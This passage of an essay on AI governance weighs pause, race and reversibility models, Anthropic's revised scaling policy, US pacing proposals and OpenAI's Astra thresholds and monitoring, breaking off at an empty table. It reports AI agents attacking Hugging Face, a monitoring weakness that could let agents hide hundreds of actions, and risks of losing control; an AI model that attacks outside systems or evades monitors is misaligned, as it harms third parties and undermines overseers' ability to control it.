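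Growiec and Prettner mainly weigh extinction against wealth, while most of the gain in Bostrom's model comes from longer lives. The economist Charles Jones studied a similar planner in 2024 and, according to Bostrom, found that it would accept far more risk if AI also reduced death rates. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses. According to a later correction, a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was best. Small changes to such models can shift their recommendation from launching now to waiting, so it would be unwise to rely on any single result.

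### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that progress will arrive no more than a year late. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan doesn't try to find the best launch date.

The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work. There is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. The deadline allows 12 more months, or 30 in total. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% for all three together.

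To bring the final model under this ceiling, a company would need about 17 months with all its computing power in safety research, at the productivity Gan takes as standard. Let a be the true productivity as a fraction of that standard. The work then takes 17.2 / a months, and the deadline allows 30, so the regulator can keep both promises only if

17.2 / a ≤ 30, or a ≥ 0.57

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the standard, no schedule of pauses or limits can satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline. Higher productivity doesn't guarantee success, because the company also needs some computing power to build the stronger models.

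Gan proposes a plan that comes fairly close to this minimum. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. Then it follows its original full-speed development schedule, a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then it has four times as much and can do the planned development with an eighth of its capacity instead of half. It puts the other seven eighths into safety. This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the standard. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

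| Plan | Productivity needed | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None, but it breaks the ceiling | 75% at standard productivity | None | None |
| A year of learning, then all spare capacity on safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69, 2% at standard productivity | 13% | All |
| Cheapest plan of this kind at standard productivity | 1 | 8% at standard productivity | 4.1% | 52% |

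The safest plan gives customers no services for 30 months. Its five-year loss is only 13% because the final models are so useful that most of the value comes after those 30 months. A firm that went bankrupt or a patient who died in the second year would not benefit from those later services. The plan with the smallest loss has 7.5 months of learning and then gives customers 39% of the computing power. Gan doesn't convert the lost services and the risk into a common unit, so regulators still have to decide how much safety is worth.

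These inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Gan sets the standard productivity to match the AI Futures Project's opinion that a certain safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and assumes that the regime is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. The 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a guess, and nobody knows whether the productivity of real safety research exceeds it.

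Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger much lower, at 5 to 10%. The 0.57 bound stays the same when Gan lowers the overall risk, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the risk at full speed were 10% and the ceiling stayed at 4.9% a month, the required productivity would fall to about 0.2.

Some safety improvements need no delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues at full speed. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of their services over 18 months, equal to about two months of average service. If the company slows capability research instead, customers wait longer both for better models and for the computing power that the finished research would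 free up.

### Early and late pauses

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when a pause does the most good. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. No later pause of this kind does better. Existing models are still fairly safe at that point, and whatever researchers learn protects people from every later model.

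Gan counts the danger from each model that already exists, whereas in Bostrom's basic model catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a late pause looks less harmful in Bostrom's model. In Gan's full-speed scenario, about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. Pausing after about month 16 increases the total risk if the company keeps safety research at its usual share of computing power, because people are exposed to a very dangerous model for longer and little development remains for the pause to make safer.

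If Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts only after about nine months. That pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at the start, so even then starting too early adds only about three percentage points. A regulator that enforces a monthly ceiling may also be unable to wait, because a later pause can't undo the months in which companies have already exceeded the ceiling.

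### When a pause makes matters worse

A pause on training new models may leave chip factories and data centres running. When the pause ends, companies can apply the accumulated computing power and better methods all at once. Researchers call this an overhang. If computing power doubles every six months, a company has four times as much after a one-year pause. In Gan's model, that makes its research twice as fast as when the pause began.

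Faster research after a pause can lower the risk. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. This is because the company passes through the later, dangerous stages more quickly, spending less time exposed to state risk. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk.

This result assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, or gives society too little time to adapt, the overhang could easily outweigh the benefit. A pause that also limited new data centres would leave a smaller overhang, but it would cost customers and investors more.

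Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Badly written rules could burden useful products without reducing the real danger. An exemption for national security could move research into secret military projects, and strict enforcement could require a dangerous amount of surveillance and state control. Developers that pause while others continue may lose their lead.

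Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, and some can't happen together. For example, a call for a pause that everyone ignores can't turn into a permanent ban. He also accepts that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might still increase funding for safety research.

A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials might likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived, because the danger would be immediate and the benefits years away. Even consistent people could keep delaying. If the decision always belonged to fairly young and healthy people, each generation would have good reason to wait a few more decades, and by then a new generation would be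 in charge. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

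## Can one developer keep its options open while rivals press on?

Competition can also cut a useful wait short. In the publishing example, waiting for a perfect test was worth 63 and publishing at once was worth 10, but no other company could act in the meantime. If a rival publishes a similar model first, the developer loses customers. If such models are dangerous, the developer's test can no longer prevent the harm.

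Suppose a rival commits first with probability q, which leaves the developer with −50. Waiting is then worth

63(1 − q) − 50q

This is more than 10 only while q is below about 47%. With the weaker test, which made waiting worth 33, the limit is about 28%. These limits depend heavily on how much the rival's step hurts the developer. If it only reduced the developer's payoff to zero, waiting for the perfect test would be better for any q up to 84%.

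A longer wait gives the rival more time to commit. If the rival has a 5% chance of committing each month, q reaches 47% after about a year. At 10% a month, it takes six months. A developer can run a three-month test with little risk of being overtaken if a rival would need many months to reach its present capability, but not if its lead is only two weeks.

These calculations treat q as fixed, but the rival is probably making the same ones about the developer, and each may hurry because it expects the other to.

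### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

It would be natural to expect both sides to hold back if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. In his model, two players compete to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and yields a prize V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

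leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

and D isn't in this formula at all. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a side that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

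D still affects whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader expects to gain only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A player there deploys even though it expects to lose by deploying, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80% likely to be aligned, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize. If the prize is 20, the leader can expect 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower −20, so each player tries to go first. The suicide region, where players race to deploy even though the leader expects a loss, covers every prize between 12.5 and 37.5. If each player instead lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 262.5. Even with the smaller loss of 100, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait for a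 prize of 62.5.

The race gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. A player that puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70% has an extra reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", worth D × (0.8 − 0.7). With D at 100, the premium is 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the AGI had no economic value. This reasoning resembles the argument for keeping careful developers at the frontier. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to deploy first.

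For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race. The disaster might convince everyone that D is larger than they thought, but a larger D changes nothing when D cancels out, and it makes players who trust themselves more than their rivals move faster. He thinks the disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### Penalising the leader or sharing the prize

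A regulator could change them through liability, by making the leader deposit money before deployment and keeping the deposit if the leader went ahead without an independent safety certificate. The follower deposits nothing, so this cost doesn't cancel. In Tan's formula, a liability of 2D makes the leader wait as long as the planner would.

Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum also helps. In the example, a liability of 50 doubles the prize at which a player races, from 12.5 to 25. His formula may overstate the sum required. In the formula, the leader pays only if the AGI proves misaligned, but the deposit he describes is forfeited for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would deter racing as much as a deposit of 200 that is lost only if the AGI is misaligned.

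The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the follower gets half, going first brings no advantage. In the example, giving the follower 40% is enough to make both players wait for the planner's threshold of 62.5. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the follower's share would have to be about 49%.

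Both remedies need somebody to enforce them. A regulator in one country can't easily take a deposit from a developer in another. Under prize-sharing, the loser has to trust a promise from a winner that, on Tan's assumptions, now dominates it completely.

Tan also wants inspections, so that players who see that their rival is years from AGI can take their time. But inspections might show that the rival is about to succeed, which could push the player who is behind to deploy an unsafe system immediately. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

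### When restraint can last

Tan's players compare leading, with a payoff of −14, with following, with a payoff of −20. Both would get zero if neither deployed, but Tan leaves this outcome out because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy regardless.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include it. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose between a careful and an accelerated path, and one of them is certain to build AGI. Getting there first is worth A and second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still has a chance x, below 50%, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

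(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, so the left-hand side is 16. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. If c is 30, each country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 14 |
| Country accelerates | 46 | 30 |

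A careful country now has no reason to accelerate as long as its rival is careful too. But if the rival accelerates, the country does better by accelerating as well, so a race is also stable. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side believes about the other, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways to verify what rivals are doing.

The two models agree about the right-hand column. If the rival is accelerating anyway, joining it gains 30 − 14 = 16, and this stays the same however large c is, just as Tan says. In the left-hand column c doesn't cancel, because nobody suffers the loss if both countries are careful. If the rival accelerates with probability q, restraint is better when

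c(1 − q) > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

This holds while q is below 47% when c is 30, and up to 90% when c is 160. A worse catastrophe is therefore a stronger deterrent, unless the rival is certain to go ahead. Tan's conclusion that the catastrophe's size is irrelevant depends on that certainty.

This result also depends on the rival deploying at the same moment and with the same precautions. Yet Tan assumes elsewhere in his model that safety improves with research time. If one player's restraint led the other to deploy later, when the AGI was 90% likely to be aligned, the follower's payoff would be −10 instead of −20, which is better than the −14 from rushing. If D, the size of the catastrophe, is 1,000, the follower gets −100 from restraint and −194 from rushing, so the size of the catastrophe matters again.

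Two further assumptions are doubtful for everyday AI products but more plausible for the extreme case. The first is that the winner takes everything. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, and if the follower could expect 30% of the prize, nobody in the example would race for less than about 31. But an AGI that rapidly improved itself might leave the follower with nothing. The second assumption is that both players lose equally in a disaster. After a serious but survivable accident, the company responsible faces lawsuits and angry customers that its rival doesn't, which works like a liability. Extinction would harm both equally, so the cancellation is most complete for the worst catastrophes.

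As support, Tan cites the race between the United States and China, which sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about extinction. This is weak evidence, since governments that didn't believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that keep developing AI for many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Each country earns something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C what a careful country earns if both are careful, and F what it would earn by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one strategy, restraint lasts when

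[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With c at 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating, but at a 50% chance it has to yield 6 more. Restraint is therefore easiest to arrange while AGI seems some way off.

A weakness of this model is its assumption that both countries know the risk and agree about it. If one believes c is 30 and the other believes it is 10, the second accelerates regardless and the first does best to follow. Cooperation may also fail for reasons that neither paper includes. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, lets the two countries sabotage each other and finds that in a single round they do so, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. However, the LessWrong post *The AI Race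 Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual claim that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had to decide whether to commit to safety limits without knowing what its rivals would do. In 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

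The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argues in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

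- It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

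A model counts as highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

These conditions fit the models above quite well. With a big lead, q is low and Anthropic loses little by waiting. If every competitor is careful, Anthropic is in the left-hand column of the table, where restraint is worthwhile. The policy contains no promise for when several competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

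Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. The company adds that the political climate has turned against regulation, and that some of the protections it might need are impossible without help from others. For instance, RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

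Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, says the old text clearly presented the pledge as unconditional and calls the difference "massive".

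Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version, then became more positive. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a pledge to pause would face far more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and deploys anyway. An actual pause would also have been a believable warning to everyone else. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without copying the new risk reports. They also say that if Anthropic blames a collective problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

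In Anthropic's defence, they accept that the collective problem is real and note that the company has kept all its existing safeguards. They also doubt that it would ever have paused. The old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

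That is persuasive if the pledge had no effect on other developers. But if rivals believed it, the pledge could have lowered q by giving them less reason to fear that Anthropic would rush ahead. It could also have encouraged a reckless rival that hoped to overtake. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which addresses the reckless rival but not the rivals that the pledge might have reassured.

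Anthropic later clarified, in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applies. So the company has kept its option to pause, but its rivals can no longer count on it to pause.

### How far could the United States slow down?

A government can restrain all the companies in its country at once, which no developer can do. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes how the United States might begin alone. The group, a forecasting organization that is the source of many of the numbers in Gan's model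 of a ceiling and a deadline, calls its ideas tentative and says it worked them out in less than a week.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | They could still make existing models cheaper to run and store up training data |
| Fixed shares | Use at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows early progress most, when slowing matters least |
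| Older AI researchers | Use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Stay below a set risk, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors | Assessors could be wrong, or give in to pressure |

Companies would have to publish the safety research because regulators can't easily tell safety work from work on capabilities. A company that used this computing power to make its models stronger would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. AI Futures Project suggests starting with the pause if danger is close, then moving to either of the next two proposals, and eventually to the risk limit. It considers the risk limit the best proposal if regulators can run it well, because a company could then go faster whenever it had shown that this was safe.

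AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A halt would slow China too, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American discoveries. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by states, so if they raced ahead, China might steal the results almost at once. If they improved their security during a slowdown, their lead could be larger when it mattered.

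If the estimate is right, the United States has roughly a year to use for caution and could speed up again if China came close. But the estimate rests on the group's judgement and depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying. It also doesn't apply to one company acting alone. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could still copy OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's American competitors would be closer to it than the Chinese ones anyway. According to the group, an agreement with China could provide years or even decades, but it would take longer to arrange and need much stricter checks.

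The group is confident that strong limits should be in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose the limits immediately. Waiting saves the lead for the most dangerous period, but a government that waits may change its mind or recognise the moment too late. All would start with small trials, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety research.

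### Amodei's essay and the responses

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. This is the easiest of his proposals to carry out alone, because it doesn't require a company to fall behind its rivals.

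The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If competitors let the same evaluators in, each would have better evidence of whether the others were holding back, but an evaluator can't make a company slow down.

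The US government showed little interest in doing so. Axios reported in mid-September that President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, and the Associated Press later reported his promise never to "stifle" it. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

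A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to it. Neither limits how fast anyone may build, but they could slightly lower each government's estimate of q if the two sides use them to show what their developers are holding back.

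## How can a plan be built so that its steps can be undone?

Whatever its rivals do, a developer can arrange its own steps so that it can retreat if an assumption proves false. Before each step it can ask five questions:

- What does the step remove?
- Who could restore it?
- How long would that take, and what would it cost?
- Which signal would show that the step was a mistake?
- Who has to act on that signal?

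Schubert and Garfinkel's measure of reversibility covers only the cost of going back. The questions about signals and people matter as much, because a step that anyone could undo in five minutes is still permanent if nobody notices that it went wrong. A developer can rely on reversing a step only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < time until the harm is permanent

For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A faster off switch would not have helped, because OpenAI could already have stopped the agents within minutes if it had known they were responsible.

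### Testing a three-step plan

The table applies the five questions to a developer that trains a frontier model, releases it in stages and then lets it lead safety research.

| Question | Train the model | Release it in stages | Let it lead safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the step remove? | Ignorance of how to build such a model, and the money spent | The freedom to withdraw the model without hurting anyone | The staff's practice in doing and judging research |
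| Who could restore it? | The developer can delete the model, but nobody can make people forget the method | The developer, unless it has published the weights | People who can still do the research themselves |
| How long would it take? | Minutes for the model | Hours to switch it off, months for some customers to adapt | Months or years to hire and train people |
| Which signal would show a mistake? | A dangerous test result or an attempt to escape | Reports of misuse or harm | Results that people can't reproduce |
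| Who has to act? | Engineers who may stop a run without asking anyone | Managers who will lose revenue | Managers who may have only the model's word for what is wrong |

Handing safety research over to the model is the hardest step to undo, because it also weakens the controls on training and release. Once the model leads the research, the developer relies partly on the model's own results to decide whether to release it more widely and train a successor. The developer can guard against this by keeping some evidence that the model plays no part in producing.

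The developer may also want to stop the model's research without cutting off customers. If one switch controls both the research and customer access, managers will hesitate to use it. With separate switches, they can stop the riskier work and keep the revenue.

### Small steps before large ones

In the earlier example of a plan with three uncertain conditions, moving the irreversible step from first to last cut the chance of unrecoverable loss from 48.8% to 12.8%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar order. In August 2026, the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. However, a small run may not reveal what a large one would produce.

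Staged release applies the same idea to users. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The company gave a limited number of its staff access and monitored what the model did. OpenAI soon saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, so it paused access. It then wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. OpenAI could still withdraw the model because hardly anyone depended on it yet.

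A small release stage can easily miss a rare fault. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of showing it. The developer would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. After a full release with ten million tasks a day, the fault would appear about 100 times a day.

Each stage of a release adds people who would lose something if the developer withdrew the model. A developer that plans to stop after a bad result therefore needs to look hardest for one in the early stages, even though its sample is smallest then.

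### Thresholds fixed in advance

People who want to continue can usually find a reason to, whatever a test shows, so many safety plans say beforehand which results will count as bad. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities. It rates a model's cyber capability as critical if the model can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real systems;
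- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it then paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI dealt with the ambiguity that Anthropic had complained of in its own thresholds by treating an uncertain result as if the model had reached the level.

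OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI released Astra in September even though the model had crossed the threshold. The framework allows the release of a critical model once OpenAI judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Crossing the threshold led to several weeks of extra security work, which may have been the right response. But a plan to "stop at the threshold" also has to specify what must stop and who decides when it can start again.

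Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework as its models approached the limits. It had decent reasons, since much of the document dates from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes. Some changes, such as more monitoring during training, made OpenAI's practice stricter. However, a company that can rewrite its rules just as they begin to matter can also loosen them.

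Legislators can't easily correct a threshold once it is law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a leading reasoning model, apparently after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had passed, changing the figure would have taken a new law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update such definitions.

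### Keeping the off switch working

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a system in which detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and send anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

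This rule has a good default, because nobody has to prove danger before stopping, but it may still be too slow. An agent working at 50 times human speed, the rate Greenblatt imagines for AI systems after a full handover, could do more than a week's work in an hour.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs for the monitored work. A manager short of computing power could therefore free a sixth of the total by turning the monitoring off.

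A switch also fails if nobody sees a reason to use it. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

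When the monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the customer to review the action and decide whether to continue, although someone who wants the task finished is not the best judge of whether it should stop.

If a developer switches off an AI that does research, people need to be able to take over its work. The developer can keep staff in practice by having them repeat some of the AI's projects without its help, which can also expose errors. If 10% of the AI's results are wrong and staff can recognise a wrong result when they repeat the work, repeating ten projects has a 65% chance of exposing at least one error, and repeating 50 has a 99.5% chance. But this practice looks wasteful until the developer needs those skills, so it is easy to cut. The best researchers may also not want to spend time repeating work a machine has already done.

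Governments need such a reserve too. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts who could advise the US government in an emergency. Many would presumably come from AI companies, so the government would also need some experts with no stake in what it decides.

### Fallbacks that rest on other conditions

A developer that slows down or switches off an AI system gains time but still needs another plan to follow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four broad ways governments might respond to advanced AI, each of which seems to depend on different conditions.

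| Scenario | What governments do | What it seems to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, then halt frontier development together | Rivals agree to stop and can check on each other |
| US National Project | The United States races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide | The United States wins and can control what it builds |
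| Light-Touch | Governments leave companies mostly free, much as they do today | Companies solve the safety problems in time |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Countries can find and damage these projects without starting a war |

Dickens wants this kind of breadth, but the scenarios can interfere with one another. A national project would give other countries little reason to trust a later American offer to halt, and a campaign of sabotage could have the same effect. Building an off switch does less damage to the alternatives, because a government that has learned to track chips and inspect data centres can still decide to race or to leave companies alone.

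Barnett and Scher favour the off switch and consider the risk in the other three scenarios unacceptable, so their report describes where the world might go rather than four equally good fallbacks. It is still useful for planning because some preparations help in several scenarios. Securing model weights, for example, would help a national project stay ahead and would make it harder for thieves to continue developing AI during a halt.

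### Building the brakes

Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably slow down for several years as it approached superintelligence. For the real world, he puts more weight on being able to slow down if the evidence of danger strengthens.

He thinks a system of restraint needs both "red-lighting", which stops dangerous development, and "green-lighting", which allows a developer to continue once it has shown that the next step is safe enough. He expects fewer governments to join a system without green-lighting. He also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before development restarts, because other dangers continue during the delay.

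Within one country, an agency could do this in much the same way that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. It is much harder between rival countries. Inspectors might need to see an American developer's technical secrets to judge whether its next model was safe, and the United States would expect Chinese inspectors to pass those secrets on.

The brakes also wear out. Governments can track large data centres, but they can't easily tell whether somebody has found a better algorithm. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If a secret project has a fraction s of the computing power of a leader that has paused, it catches up after

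8 × log₂(1/s) months

This is 27 months for a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power and 53 months for one with a hundredth. The true figures could be higher, because research would probably slow during a pause, or lower, if AI systems sped it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous systems for a few years, but a pause of several decades would be much harder to sustain.

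His two main worries about the restrictions themselves are that one country or coalition might gain too much power by enforcing them, and that democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian governments.

Winter and Bullock propose a milder version that they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They would protect whistleblowers, hire more experts, test models themselves, help companies protect their model weights, and require companies to report on their models. The reports needn't be much of a burden. A proposed American rule, later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months.

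Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would hardly affect innovation. This is convincing for the emails but less so for security, because OpenAI reports that its stricter security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Winter and Bullock want security standards to be voluntary, which keeps the burden low but lets companies ignore them.

They also decided not to recommend much wider emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. That fear is reasonable, but without those powers a government may be well informed and still unable to act. They point out that the US Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Their partial answer is to pass rules in advance that take effect only if a specific event happens.

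Somebody still has to decide when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and Bullock (2026) admits that people may not agree on this. One reader replied that deciding when to act is a separate problem from building the capacity to act, and a harder one.

Preparation makes the decision somewhat easier. If a dangerous capability doubles every six months and a government needs two years to set up a regulator, it has to start when the capability is at a sixteenth of the level it fears. Many people would find the evidence at that point unconvincing. A regulator that already exists and needs only six months to act can wait until the capability is at half that level.

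The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests setting thresholds for automated AI research in advance. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or services for customers. People who disagree about the danger might all accept this, since those who doubt it don't expect anyone to reach the threshold. The proposal depends on finding measurable thresholds and an agency willing to apply them.

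### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026, which gives some idea of how a developer uses its brakes in practice.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
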